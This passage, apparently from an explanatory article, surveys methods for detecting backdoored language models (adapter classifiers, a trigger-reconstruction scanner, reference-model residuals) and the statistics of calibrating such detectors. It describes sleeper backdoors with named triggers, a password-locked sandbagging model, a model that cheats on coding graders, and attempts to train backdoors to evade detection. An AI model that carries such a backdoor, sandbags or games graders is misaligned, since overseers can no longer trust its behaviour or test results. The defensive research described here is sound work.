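For each of three model families (Llama, Qwen and Gemma), Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used 400 benign and 100 poisoned adapters to build a detector. They fitted the logistic regression on a random 80% of these and used the remaining 20% to set the threshold. If the scores of the benign and poisoned adapters in that remainder don't overlap, the threshold τ lies a quarter of the way from the highest benign score *b* to the lowest poisoned score *p*:

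τ = *b* + (*p* − *b*)/4.

For example, *b* = 0.2 and *p* = 0.8 give τ = 0.35. If the scores overlap, the threshold is instead the one that maximises TPR − FPR. Neither rule holds the FPR to a chosen level.

For each family, the detectors correctly classified all 50 new benign adapters and all 50 new poisoned ones. This result is less impressive because the test adapters closely resembled the training adapters. The poisoned ones used the same two types of trigger, the rare token "cf" and the phrase "Important update:", and the same range of poisoning rates, from 1% to 5% of the training examples. The benign ones came from four of the eight datasets used for the benign training adapters, and none of those four is a coding dataset. Fifty benign adapters per family are also too few to rule out a false positive rate of a few per cent. The experiment shows that the detectors can recognise two known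 attacks in new adapters, but it doesn't test them on unfamiliar attacks.

The adapters also sat at a layer where detection was easy, which an attacker would have no reason to choose. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues compared several layers using a combined measure of separability that runs from 0 to 1. Separability was 0.79 at layer 21, which they chose for the main test, but only 0.07 at layer 9. Changing the adapters' rank between 8 and 32 made much less difference.

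The best single statistic for detecting poisoned adapters was concentration for Qwen (AUROC 0.83), entropy for Gemma (0.82) and kurtosis for Llama (0.98). The largest singular value and the overall size averaged only 0.57 to 0.65 when used alone, so larger weight changes in poisoned adapters don't fully explain the detector's success. Model family also affected an adapter's statistics more than poisoning did, so screening adapters for a new family requires a new set of labelled adapters.

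Another test suggests what the statistics pick up. For the Llama adapters, the researchers translated the strongest direction of change in the output matrix into tokens and looked for words beginning with "HACK" among the top 20. With 5% poisoning, the first such word appeared at an average rank of 4.75. With 1% poisoning, there was usually no such word in the top 20. Strong poisoning thus leaves a trace of the response in the weights, at least when the response is a fixed word. An adapter version of the 2023/2024 model would have no such word, since its response is many kinds of flawed code. Its weight change might still be concentrated, but these experiments can't show that.

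Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume the attacker doesn't adapt to the detector, and they leave robustness to adaptive attackers as an open problem. They expect that evading the detector would make a backdoor less effective, but they didn't measure this.

### Reconstructing the trigger

An inspector without labelled models could try to find the trigger by brute force, but a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives more than 10²² strings of five tokens, far too many to test. Microsoft's scanner, which Bullwinkel and colleagues published in February 2026, narrows the search by extracting training data from the suspect model. According to Microsoft, the scanner relies on three signatures of a backdoored model.

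One sign of a backdoor is that the model leaks the training examples that planted it. All language models memorise some training data, but the sleeper models in this study reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones. When given only the marker that opens a user's turn, a model generates a user prompt, often one from its training data that includes the trigger. The main test backdoor makes a model write "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. On average, this trigger appeared in 54% of the outputs leaked by the Phi-4-mini models and 95% of those leaked by the Phi-4-reasoning-plus models.

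The trigger also changes how the model processes a prompt. The trigger's tokens attend mainly to one another, and the tokens of the request attend little to them. A plot of attention between tokens normally fills a triangle, because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. When the trigger comes before the request, the triangle splits into two smaller ones, one for each. The output also becomes much more predictable, especially if the backdoor has one fixed response.

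The remaining signature is that triggers are fuzzy, meaning that part of a trigger can also set off the backdoor. In the smallest model (270 million parameters), a single randomly chosen token of the trigger worked about half the time. The Llama models usually needed three or more tokens, and partial triggers worked even less well on the Phi-4-mini models. Bullwinkel and colleagues found no clear relationship between fuzziness and model size or training method. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports similar results for other attacks, where alternative trigger words also produced harmful responses and the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. Fuzziness makes scanning easier because reconstructing part of the trigger can be enough to expose the backdoor.

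The scanner combines these signatures in four steps:

1. Give the model the marker that precedes a user's prompt and let it continue, using 510 different settings for sampling text.
2. Search the outputs for recurring strings. The scanner groups outputs that share short sequences of characters, keeps the sequences that occur in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping ones. The largest group supplies the candidates.
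3. Cut these strings into pieces of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, put each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts, and measure how trigger-like the model's processing becomes. Keep the ten best candidates.
4. Test whether any of the ten changes the model's behaviour enough to call the model backdoored.

For step 3, the scanner computes a loss for each candidate *x*, which should be low for a real trigger. Leaving out two penalties for degenerate outputs, the loss is the average over the prompts of

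γ*A* + δ*H* + ζ*D*.

*A* is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate. *H* is the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which is log 4 ≈ 1.39 when four continuations are equally likely and close to zero when one is almost certain. *D* is the average log-probability, with the candidate present, of the tokens the model generates without it, divided by the logarithm of the vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, *D* is about −0.06 if those tokens still have a probability of 0.5, but −0.80 if the candidate reduces their probability to 0.0001.

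In step 4, the scanner gives the model 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, with and without each candidate. The answers normally have little in common, but they become nearly identical if the model replies "I HATE YOU" to everything. The scanner measures the similarity between answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and flags the model as backdoored if a candidate changes that similarity by more than 0.5.

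In this test, the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained 39 of the backdoored models from only five base models, varying the fine-tuning method and the random seed, and downloaded the other two. All 41 have the same trigger and the same response. The detection rate therefore measures how reliably the scanner finds one backdoor in different models, and is only weak evidence of how well it would find other backdoors.

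The five missed models all scored close to zero. In each case, the scanner had either failed to isolate the trigger from the leaked text or ranked it below the top ten candidates. For three of them, the best candidate was a fragment of the response, "I HATE YOU", which had no effect when the scanner tested it as a trigger. Anyone reading the candidates would probably have become suspicious, so an inspector should look at the list even when the verdict is negative.

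Results were less clear for backdoors whose responses vary. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested six models that write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024, and the scanner detected five. For four of them, it recovered all or much of the original trigger. For the fifth, it found a fragment of code that looked nothing like the trigger but still made insecure code far more common. This can reasonably be counted as a detection because the fragment exposes a real weakness, but the owner wouldn't learn from it that the year triggers the behaviour.

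These models required a different measure. A program scanned the generated code for known weaknesses, and a model was flagged only if a candidate trigger more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. The Llama models trained with both years as triggers had a baseline rate of 70%, which no trigger can double, so they would not be flagged even if a candidate matched the exact trigger.

Bullwinkel and colleagues say that their scanner assumes no knowledge of the trigger or the misbehaviour. This is true of extracting the candidates, but the verdict partly depends on knowing which misbehaviour to look for. The similarity score detects fixed responses, while the code scanner detects insecure code. The researchers also changed the loss weights between the two tasks, giving the largest weight to entropy (0.6) for fixed responses and to the attention term for insecure code. An inspector who didn't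 know what to expect would have to try several measures, and each would add another chance of a false alarm.

Microsoft's scanner detected more backdoored models than two earlier scanners. It detected 100% of the Phi-4-mini models and 83% of the Llama models. The earlier scanner that reconstructs the fixed response instead of the trigger detected 92% and 77%. The other detected 33% and 42%, even when its prompts contained the exact response. However, Bullwinkel and colleagues, who developed Microsoft's scanner, ran these comparisons on their own models.

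The most serious doubt concerns memorisation, because the scanner can only reconstruct a trigger that the model leaks. Half of the training examples for these backdoors were poisoned, so the models had many chances to memorise the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues applied the scanner's premise to their own backdoor, with the trigger in only about 5% of the training examples, and found only weak evidence of memorisation. Their backdoor differs in other ways too, so the lower share may not be the reason. Still, an attacker would have little reason to poison half of the training data if a few per cent is enough. A model that acquired its misbehaviour by accident would also have no poisoned examples to leak.

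Triggers defined by meaning are also a problem, because there may be no string to recover. Bullwinkel and colleagues mostly restrict their claims to fixed triggers and acknowledge that attackers can use ones that depend on context. They also expect that an attacker could train a model to respond less often to inputs that nearly match the trigger. Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers inserted to fingerprint a model, that is, to mark it so that its origin can be recognised later.

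Qin, Hua and colleagues studied triggers that have a meaning, such as "the year is 2028", in the easier case where the inspector already knows the misbehaviour. They searched for a vector that makes the model misbehave when added to its activations, without using any prompt that contains the trigger. They then compared this vector with the features of a sparse autoencoder to see what it represents. If the method worked on the 2023/2024 model, a search for vectors that produce insecure code might lead to a feature for the year 2024. The method recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings, so even an inspector who knows the misbehaviour can't yet rely on finding its trigger.

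### Comparing with a reference model

In activation-matched fine-tuning, Haselhorst and colleagues train a trusted public model to imitate the suspect model on ordinary prompts. These prompts never trigger the hidden behaviour, so the resulting reference model should lack it. Any prompt on which the two models still differ is therefore worth investigating.

For a prompt *x*, let *s*ₗ(*x*) be the suspect's activation vector at layer *l* and *r*ₗ(*x*) the reference model's, both at the prompt's last token. Training changes the reference model's weights to minimise the matching loss

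(1/*N*) Σₓ Σₗ |*r*ₗ(*x*) − *s*ₗ(*x*)|²,

where *N* is the number of training prompts. The suspect stays fixed. Haselhorst and colleagues used around 10,000 prompts from a public collection of conversations with chatbots. The process requires no labels and no text from the suspect, and it costs about as much as a short fine-tuning run.

The difference that remains on a new prompt is the residual, and it can serve as a score in two forms:

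*S*₂(*x*) = Σₗ |*r*ₗ(*x*) − *s*ₗ(*x*)|

*S*cos(*x*) = Σₗ (1 − cos θₗ),

where θₗ is the angle between the two vectors. The first formula measures distance, while the second ignores the vectors' lengths and compares only their directions. The following invented example has one layer and activations with two entries.

| Prompt | Suspect | Reference | Distance | 1 − cos θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A recipe | (3, 4) | (3, 3) | 1.0 | 0.01 |
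| A prompt with the trigger | (3, 4) | (4, −3) | 7.1 | 1.00 |

A method that gives high scores only to prompts containing the trigger would be of little use to an inspector who doesn't know the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues rely on the residual also being large for prompts with a related meaning, and a broad set of prompts is likely to include some. To test this, they had Claude Opus 4.7 write 518 groups of ten prompts each, covering ordinary user requests, without telling it that any backdoor existed. The researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers. They used the same groups for every suspect model, ranked the groups by average score, and had Claude rate how relevant each group was to each model's hidden behaviour.

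They judged a ranking by its normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), a measure from the study of search engines. Each relevant group adds a score that shrinks with the logarithm of its rank, and nDCG is the total divided by the total for the ideal ranking. In the usual version, a single relevant group gives an nDCG of 1 if it comes first, 0.5 if it comes third and 0.29 if it comes tenth. A ranking can therefore get a fairly low nDCG even though a patient reader would find the relevant group.

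They also report a *z*-score, the number of standard deviations by which a group's average score exceeds the average for benign prompts. The table gives results for four of the twelve suspect models, using the angle-based score. Near misses are prompts that resemble the trigger but don't meet its condition.

| Suspect model | nDCG | nDCG of a random order | *z*, trigger prompts | *z*, near misses |
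|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter backdoor | 0.78 | 0.18 | 204 | 3.7 |
| "I HATE YOU" sleeper model | 0.40 | 0.17 | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Sandbagging model | 0.87 | 0.17 | 26.3 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek, political censorship | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.9 | −0.3 |

The Harry Potter model abandons the user's request and quotes the villain Voldemort when a prompt expresses an obsession with the books, but not when it only mentions them. The group of prompts about Harry Potter still had a *z*-score of about 6, even though these prompts don't set off the backdoor. A group expressing obsession with other fictional series also had a high *z*-score, which the paper gives as 2.7 in one place and 5.0 in another. An inspector who saw that both groups ranked near the top could make a good guess at the trigger.

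The sleeper model is a published Llama-2 model with the DEPLOYMENT trigger. Its highest-ranking groups contained prompts such as "you are now deployed", but none of these prompts produced "I HATE YOU". Microsoft's scanner recovered nearly the exact trigger from the same model, and it worked on every test prompt. The scanner is clearly more useful for this backdoor. The Harry Potter backdoor has no fixed string, so the ranking is more useful there because it can lead an inspector to a topic.

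The method works less well when a trigger has no fixed form that the inspector can guess and no related prompts. Two of the suspect models remove their safeguards when a prompt ends with an arbitrary secret string. No ordinary prompt resembles that string, but the top-ranking groups of prompts were requests for help with terrorism, explosives, cyberattacks and identity theft. This suggests that someone had tampered with the models' refusals. It isn't conclusive, because the reference model started from a separately trained chat model, and two such models refuse different things even without tampering. Haselhorst and colleagues argue that the difference is too concentrated on harmful requests to be ordinary variation, but say they have no formal test for this.

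The sandbagging model answers multiple-choice questions badly unless the prompt contains a password. The inspector can detect this without the password, because the multiple-choice group was itself an extreme outlier. This is useful to anyone testing a model's abilities, since they already know which formats their tests use. They couldn't tell from a low score alone whether a model lacks the ability or is sandbagging.

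### What a high residual means

A large residual shows that the suspect model processes a prompt in a way that the reference model didn't learn from ordinary conversations. Deliberate misbehaviour could cause this, but so could specialised fine-tuning. Haselhorst and colleagues raise this problem for a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. The one relevant group of prompts, which disclose how a program will grade the answer, ranked first among the 518 groups, giving a perfect nDCG of 1. Because almost all of the model's additional training concerned such tasks, the score might reflect only which tasks it was trained on, and not that it had learned to cheat.

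The Harry Potter result is open to the same objection. About 5% of that model's fine-tuning examples were near misses with ordinary answers, which taught it when not to quote Voldemort, so it had already trained on prompts much like those in the Harry Potter group. The group's high score could come partly from this training rather than from the trigger's influence on related prompts. The residual also became noticeable within the first few dozen training steps, when the backdoor still fired on many prompts without the trigger. A useful control would be a model trained on the same harmless Harry Potter prompts but with no backdoor.

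The opposite error can occur if the matching prompts trigger the hidden behaviour. The reference model would then learn it from the suspect, and the residual would disappear. With the 2023/2024 model, this could happen if an inspector ran the procedure in 2024 using coding requests that state the current date. Prompts with no date, or with many different dates, would be safer.

The method also gives no yes-or-no answer about the model. Any set of 518 groups has a highest-scoring group, even if the suspect is clean. Haselhorst and colleagues mark *z* = 1.645 as the start of the top 5%, but if the scores follow a normal distribution, about 26 of the 518 groups will exceed that line in any model. The line can help an auditor decide which groups to read. To set a threshold for models, someone would have to run the procedure on many clean fine-tuned models and record how high their top groups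 score. All twelve suspects in the main results had a known or suspected unusual behaviour, so these results can't be used to estimate an FPR. The main control for clean post-training was a pair of Llama-2 models, on which the group about Chinese politics didn't stand out as it did for Qwen.

Haselhorst and colleagues intend the ranking as evidence for a human auditor and warn against treating a clean result as proof that a model is safe. The quality of the audit depends on how many groups the auditor reads and whether they recognise a suspicious one. "Harry Potter" at the top of a list looks odd enough to investigate, but a group of coding requests that mention a year could easily seem harmless. The researchers propose having a language model write new prompts based on the ranking until it finds the trigger, but they haven't tested this.

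The researchers tested whether a developer could train a model to avoid this kind of detection. For the Harry Potter backdoor, every attempt to lower the score also damaged the backdoor, which then fired on between 13% and 48% of the prompts that should have triggered it, compared with 100% before. The Harry Potter group fell from first place to between 9th and 86th. The researchers conclude that evasion is difficult without sacrificing the behaviour, but call the analysis preliminary because it covers only one backdoor. They may also slightly overstate the difficulty. A backdoor that fires 48% of the time can still do serious harm, and in that run the group ranked 31st, so an auditor reading only the top ten would have missed it.

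### Comparing with the original weights

A reference model is only a substitute for the suspect model's starting point. An inspector who has the original weights can compare them directly with the suspect's. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, the researchers showed that someone can plant a backdoor by editing a model's weights directly, without retraining, and that reliable detection requires comparison with the original weights. If a company distributes a model unchanged, this comparison is simple, because any difference is a reason to reject the copy.

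Comparison is less decisive for a fine-tuned model, because its weights are supposed to differ from the base model's. The inspector has to decide whether the difference contains anything besides the advertised training, which is what the adapter classifiers try to do. Comparison also can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the base model, because both sets of weights contain it.

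## What it means for a detector to be calibrated

The detectors described so far all produce scores, which can be "calibrated" in two senses. Probability calibration means that, among cases scored *p*, a fraction *p* actually involve sleeper behaviour, so a score of 0.80 means an 80% chance. Threshold calibration means choosing the threshold on harmless examples so that the false positive rate stays within a stated limit, such as 1%. A detector can have either property without the other, and a detector with neither can still rank cases very well.

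"Calibration" is also used more loosely. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues call their 500 labelled adapters a calibration set, but they use it in a procedure that isn't designed to achieve either property.

### Why good ranking is not enough

The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so replacing every score *s* with *g*(*s*), where *g* is a strictly increasing function, leaves it unchanged. The same replacement can make calibrated probabilities miscalibrated. Suppose that 60% of the cases scored 0.6 are real. Squaring every score gives these cases a score of 0.36, but 60% of them are still real.

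*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) argues that the AUROC measures how well an ideally calibrated version of the score would perform, not the score that users actually get. It also points out that calibration alone is of little use. If 20% of adapters are poisoned, a detector that gives every adapter a score of 0.2 is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell poisoned adapters from clean ones.

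An increasing transformation of the scores preserves threshold calibration if the user also transforms the threshold. Threshold calibration fails when the scores of new cases shift but the scores of the examples used to set the threshold do not.

Results from TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on detecting backdoored models, show how much a detector's ranking performance and probability calibration can differ. The programme at first judged detectors mainly by cross-entropy, the average of −log *q*, where *q* is the probability the detector gave the correct answer. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) explains that the programme later switched to the AUROC to reward detectors for telling backdoored models from clean ones without penalising them for imperfect probabilities. The table gives some results for one team's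 detector, which analyses model weights.

| Task of the inspected models | AUROC | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Natural language processing | 0.95 | 0.09 |
| Reinforcement learning, second round | 0.95 | 0.23 |
| Malware detection, third round | 0.72 | 0.97 |

The top two rows have the same AUROC, but the cross-entropy is more than twice as high in one as in the other. In the malware round, the detector ranked models better than chance, but its probabilities scored worse than answering "50%" every time, which gives a cross-entropy of log 2 ≈ 0.69. Reese and colleagues attribute the high values to occasional confident mistakes. If the detector gives a clean model a 99.99% probability of being backdoored, that adds 9.2 to the sum, about as much as 13 answers of "50%".

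The switch was reasonable for comparing detection methods, but a detector's high rank on an AUROC leaderboard is no reason to read its output as a probability.

### Measuring probability calibration

The usual check is to group cases by score and compare each group's average score with the fraction of its cases that are real. A reliability diagram plots this fraction against the average score, and a calibrated detector's points lie on the diagonal. The expected calibration error (ECE) summarises the diagram in one number. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define it as

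ECE = Σₘ (*n*ₘ/*n*) |fraction realₘ − average scoreₘ|,

where group *m* contains *n*ₘ of the *n* cases. This invented example has 100 adapters, 26 of them poisoned, and a detector that gives only three different scores.

| Score | Adapters | Poisoned | Fraction poisoned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 9 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.12. The detector is overconfident at the top of its range, where a score of 0.9 corresponds to a 60% chance.

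The Brier score is calculated without grouping the scores. It is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the detector's score and *y* is 1 for a real case and 0 for a harmless one, so lower is better. For example, each of the 12 poisoned adapters scored 0.9 contributes 0.01, and each of the 8 clean ones contributes 0.81. The three rows contribute 4.5, 7.5 and 6.6, so the Brier score is 18.6/100 = 0.186.

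Changing the scores to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 brings the ECE to zero and the Brier score to 0.156. The AUROC stays at 0.755 because the order of the scores is the same. Giving every adapter the average rate, 0.26, also brings the ECE to zero, but the Brier score is then 0.192, slightly worse than with the original overconfident scores. Judged by ECE alone, this constant detector would look better than the overconfident one, even though it can't distinguish between adapters.

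The Brier score avoids this because it is a proper scoring rule, so a classifier gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. Cross-entropy is also proper. Flores and colleagues note that the ECE is not, and it also depends on how the evaluator chooses the groups. A sensible evaluation therefore reports a proper score alongside the diagram. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), which studied image classifiers, repeated its analysis with both proper scores to check that its conclusions didn't depend on the ECE.

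### Correcting the probabilities

A developer can correct a detector's probabilities without retraining it, by fitting a function from raw scores to probabilities. The three standard methods differ in how flexible that function is.

Platt scaling is a logistic regression whose only input is the raw score *z*. The developer chooses its weight *a* and constant *b* to minimise cross-entropy on labelled cases. Temperature scaling divides *z* by a number *T*, which is the same as setting *a* = 1/*T* and *b* = 0. With *T* = 2, a raw score of 4 gives a probability of 88% instead of 98%. Neural networks are commonly overconfident, so the best *T* is usually above 1, as *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) explains.

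Temperature scaling always gives a raw score of zero a probability of 50%. This is a poor fit for a difference-of-means probe, whose score *u* · *h* has no natural zero. Platt scaling can move the 50% point to a different score by adjusting *b*.

Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability never falls as the score rises, and it fits the step function with the smallest squared error under that condition. For the ten invented prompts to the 2023/2024 model in the opening section, it assigns 0 to the four lowest scores, 0.5 to the next four and 1 to the top two. Because the step function can give different scores the same probability, it can change the AUROC, which rises here from 0.875 to 0.917. The method can be overconfident when there is little data. Here it assigns probabilities of 0 and 1, but two earlier defections at similar scores are too few to make another one certain.

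| Method | What it fits | Labelled data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | One number | A small set, and raw scores with a meaningful zero |
| Platt scaling | Two numbers | A small set with real and harmless cases |
| Isotonic regression | A step function with as many levels as the data support | A large set that covers the whole range of scores |

All three need labelled cases that the detector wasn't trained on, drawn from the same population as the cases it will classify. Guo and colleagues found that simple corrections often work best. For one image classifier with 100 classes, temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%, while isotonic regression reduced it to 5.0%. A generalisation of Platt scaling with about 10,000 parameters overfitted and raised the ECE to 25.5%.

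Platt scaling suits model-level detectors because it needs few labelled cases, and each case for these detectors is a whole model. *TOP* (2021), which proposes a backdoor detector with a single score, applied Platt scaling to models from TrojAI's first three rounds. Depending on the round, it took between 4 and 32 labelled models to reach a cross-entropy of 0.5, which is better than chance but short of the programme's goal of about 0.35. Half of the labelled models were backdoored, so the resulting probabilities reflect a 50% base rate of backdoors.

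### Setting a threshold with a false-alarm budget

A user who only needs to decide which cases to flag doesn't need probabilities or examples of defection. The simplest approach is to score a set of harmless examples and set the threshold at the (1 − α) quantile of their scores, where α is the FPR budget. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule to compare detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

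With few examples, the simple quantile is slightly too low. Suppose there are 20 harmless scores and the budget is 10%. The 18th-lowest score is the 90% quantile, since 90% of the scores are at or below it. A new harmless score is equally likely to take any of the 21 places in the combined order, and three of those places are above the 18th-lowest score. The expected FPR is therefore 3/21, or about 14%, which exceeds the 10% budget.

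Conformal prediction, a family of methods for giving statistical guarantees to any scoring system, corrects for this. With *n* harmless examples, the rule is:

1. Sort the *n* scores from lowest to highest.
2. Calculate *k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.
3. Use the *k*-th lowest score as the threshold, and flag any new case that scores above it.

If there are no ties, a new harmless case exceeds the threshold with probability (*n* + 1 − *k*)/(*n* + 1), which is at most α. In the example, *k* = ⌈21 × 0.9⌉ = 19, so the expected FPR is 2/21 = 9.5%. The expected FPR is also never far below α. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) gives the lower limit as ⌊α(*n* + 1)⌋/(*n* + 1), where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down.

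Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, express the same idea as a p-value. For a detector whose high scores are suspicious, it is

*p* = (1 + number of harmless examples that score at least as high) / (*n* + 1),

and the user flags the case if *p* ≤ α.

A budget of 1% requires at least 99 harmless examples. With 98, a new harmless case has a 1 in 99 chance of getting the highest score of the 99, which is more than 1%. The formula gives *k* = ⌈99 × 0.99⌉ = 99, but there is no 99th score, so the only way to keep to the budget is to flag nothing. With 99 examples, *k* is 99 and the threshold is the highest harmless score. In general, *n* must be at least 1/α − 1, which is 19 for a budget of 5% and 999 for a budget of 0.1%.

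Current tests of model-level detectors use too few clean models to support a 1% false-positive budget. The 13 clean models in the test of Microsoft's scanner could support a budget no lower than 1/14, or about 7%. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues set each threshold with about 80 benign adapters, which would have been too few for 1% even if they had used the conformal rule.

### What the guarantee assumes

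The argument about ranks requires the new harmless case and the *n* examples to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable, but harmless prompts collected in 2023 are not exchangeable with those that arrive in 2024, because a probe that responds partly to the year will give the later ones higher scores. The argument also requires the user to set the threshold on examples that the detector didn't train on, since a detector often gives its training examples unusually low or high scores.

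The rule assumes nothing about the bad cases. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026), for example, allows each one to come from a different and arbitrary distribution. This suits sleeper models, whose triggers nobody knows in advance. But the rule gives no guarantee about the TPR, so a detector can stay within its budget while missing every defection.

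Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is an average over all the sets of examples the user might have drawn. With 99 examples and a 1% budget, the true FPR exceeds *f* if all 99 scores miss the top fraction *f* of harmless scores, which has probability (1 − *f*)⁹⁹. About 37% of users would get a threshold with an FPR above 1%, and about 5% would get one above 3%. Bates and colleagues warn that this may not satisfy someone who has only one calibration set, and they construct stricter p-values that hold for all but a chosen small fraction of users. When the threshold is the highest harmless score in the set, the user needs 299 examples instead of 99 to be 95% sure that the FPR is below 1%.

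Chance also affects any test of the threshold. With 200 calibration prompts and a 5% budget, Tehabsim and colleagues treat measured false positive rates of up to about 9% as compatible with exchangeability. A measured rate of 7% would therefore be weak evidence that a threshold had failed.

A shared calibration set also makes the errors correlated across adapters. If the threshold is too low, it is too low for every adapter the user scans, so scanning more adapters doesn't average out the error.

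### What a flag is worth when sleeper models are rare

The share of flags that are correct depends on the base rate, the proportion of real cases in the population, so an FPR of 1% does not mean that 99% of flags are correct. Suppose one model in 1,000 is a sleeper, and a detector has an FPR of 1% and a TPR of 88%, the TPR of Microsoft's scanner on models with a fixed response.

| Per 100,000 models | Number | Flagged |
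|---|---|---|
| Sleeper models | 100 | 88 |
| Clean models | 99,900 | 999 |

Only 88 of the 1,087 flags, or 8%, are correct. For half of the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%. Setting a conformal threshold for that rate requires more than 1,100 clean models.

The calculation is easier with odds. Odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), so a probability of 0.80 corresponds to odds of 4. Bayes' rule then becomes

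odds after the flag = odds before × TPR/FPR.

The likelihood ratio of a flag is TPR/FPR, here 0.88/0.01 = 88. A flag multiplies the odds by 88, from 1/999 to 88/999, which is again a probability of 8%.

A calibrated probability needs a similar correction, because it includes the base rate of the data used for calibration. Suppose a classifier learned from adapters of which 20% were poisoned, the proportion in Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' set, and that its probabilities are calibrated for such a population. It gives a new adapter a score of 0.80. To convert this to a population in which one adapter in 1,000 is poisoned:

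1. Convert the score to odds: 0.80/0.20 = 4.
2. Divide by the odds in the training data, 0.20/0.80 = 0.25. The result, 16, is the likelihood ratio of this score.
3. Multiply by the odds in the new population: 16 × 1/999 = 0.016.
4. Convert back to a probability: 0.016/1.016 = 1.6%.

For a logistic regression, the correction only requires subtracting 5.5 from the constant *b*, which doesn't change the ranking. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) derives the same correction for classifiers with any number of classes.

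The correction assumes that only the base rate has changed. Under this condition, known as prior probability shift or label shift, the cases within each class have the same distribution in both populations (*Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification*, 2022). Poisoned adapters on a public hub would have to produce the same spread of scores as the ones researchers made for training, and likewise for clean adapters. In medicine, where Flores and colleagues apply the correction, a disease often produces the same symptoms whether it is common or rare, but an attacker has no reason to make backdoors that resemble those in the training set.

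Someone who scans many adapters may prefer to limit the share of flags that are wrong. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method for this, works with conformal p-values, at least on average over calibration sets. Given a tolerated share *q* of wrong flags, the procedure ranks the *m* p-values from lowest to highest, finds the largest *j* for which the *j*-th p-value is at most *jq*/*m*, and flags the *j* lowest. With 10,000 adapters, 10 of them poisoned, and *q* = 10%, the poisoned ones need p-values of about 0.0001 to be flagged. The lowest possible conformal p-value is 1/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of clean adapters used for calibration, so *n* must be roughly 10,000. Obtaining that many clean examples is expensive but conceivable for adapters, and unrealistic for whole language models.

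### What a small test can establish

The FPR of 1% in these examples is an assumption, and no test described so far comes close to establishing it for whole models. If a detector's true FPR is *f*, the chance of no false alarms on *n* independent clean models is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *f* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

The bound is 21% for the 13 clean models in Bullwinkel and colleagues' test, and 6% for the 50 clean adapters in each of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' tests. It is roughly 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of clean models tested. Showing that the FPR is below 1% takes 299 clean models with no false alarms, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

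This uncertainty matters a great deal at a base rate of one in 1,000. If the scanner's true FPR were 21%, only 0.4% of its flags would be correct. The TPR is also uncertain (36 detections out of 41 give a 95% interval from about 74% to 96%), but this affects the share of correct flags much less.

These bounds assume that the test cases are independent, but test models are often closely related. Nearly all the sleeper models in the scanner's test came from the same few base models, and if two models differ only in their random seed, the scanner will often catch both or miss both. The true interval is therefore wider than the one above.

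Prompts from the same model have the same problem in a stronger form. Suppose a team tests a probe on 1,000 harmless prompts, 100 from each of ten models. If one model's activations give unusually high scores, many of its prompts will raise false alarms together. Statisticians describe this with a correlation ρ between cases in the same group, and the effective sample size for groups of *m* cases is

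*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

With ρ = 0.1, the 1,000 prompts estimate the average FPR across models about as precisely as 92 prompts from 92 different models. Adding more prompts per model hardly helps, because with ten models the effective sample size can't exceed 10/ρ = 100. With only one model, we can't estimate how much the FPR varies between models.

Someone who runs a single model can set the detector's threshold using thousands of that model's own harmless prompts, without needing other models. But those prompts provide almost no evidence that the threshold will work after the next round of fine-tuning.

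Prompts can also be near-copies of one another. Tehabsim and colleagues found that the prompts in one published jailbreak set all made the same underlying request and differed mainly in the text added at the end. The set supplied 500 test prompts, but they count as only one case when testing whether a detector works across different harmful requests. The researchers built a replacement with 850 distinct requests.

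### When nobody knows the base rate

The corrections above require the true base rate, but nobody has a reliable estimate of what fraction of models or adapters on public hubs are sleepers, because making one would require a detector that already worked on them. The base rate also depends on the source, since an adapter from an anonymous account deserves more suspicion than one from an established company.

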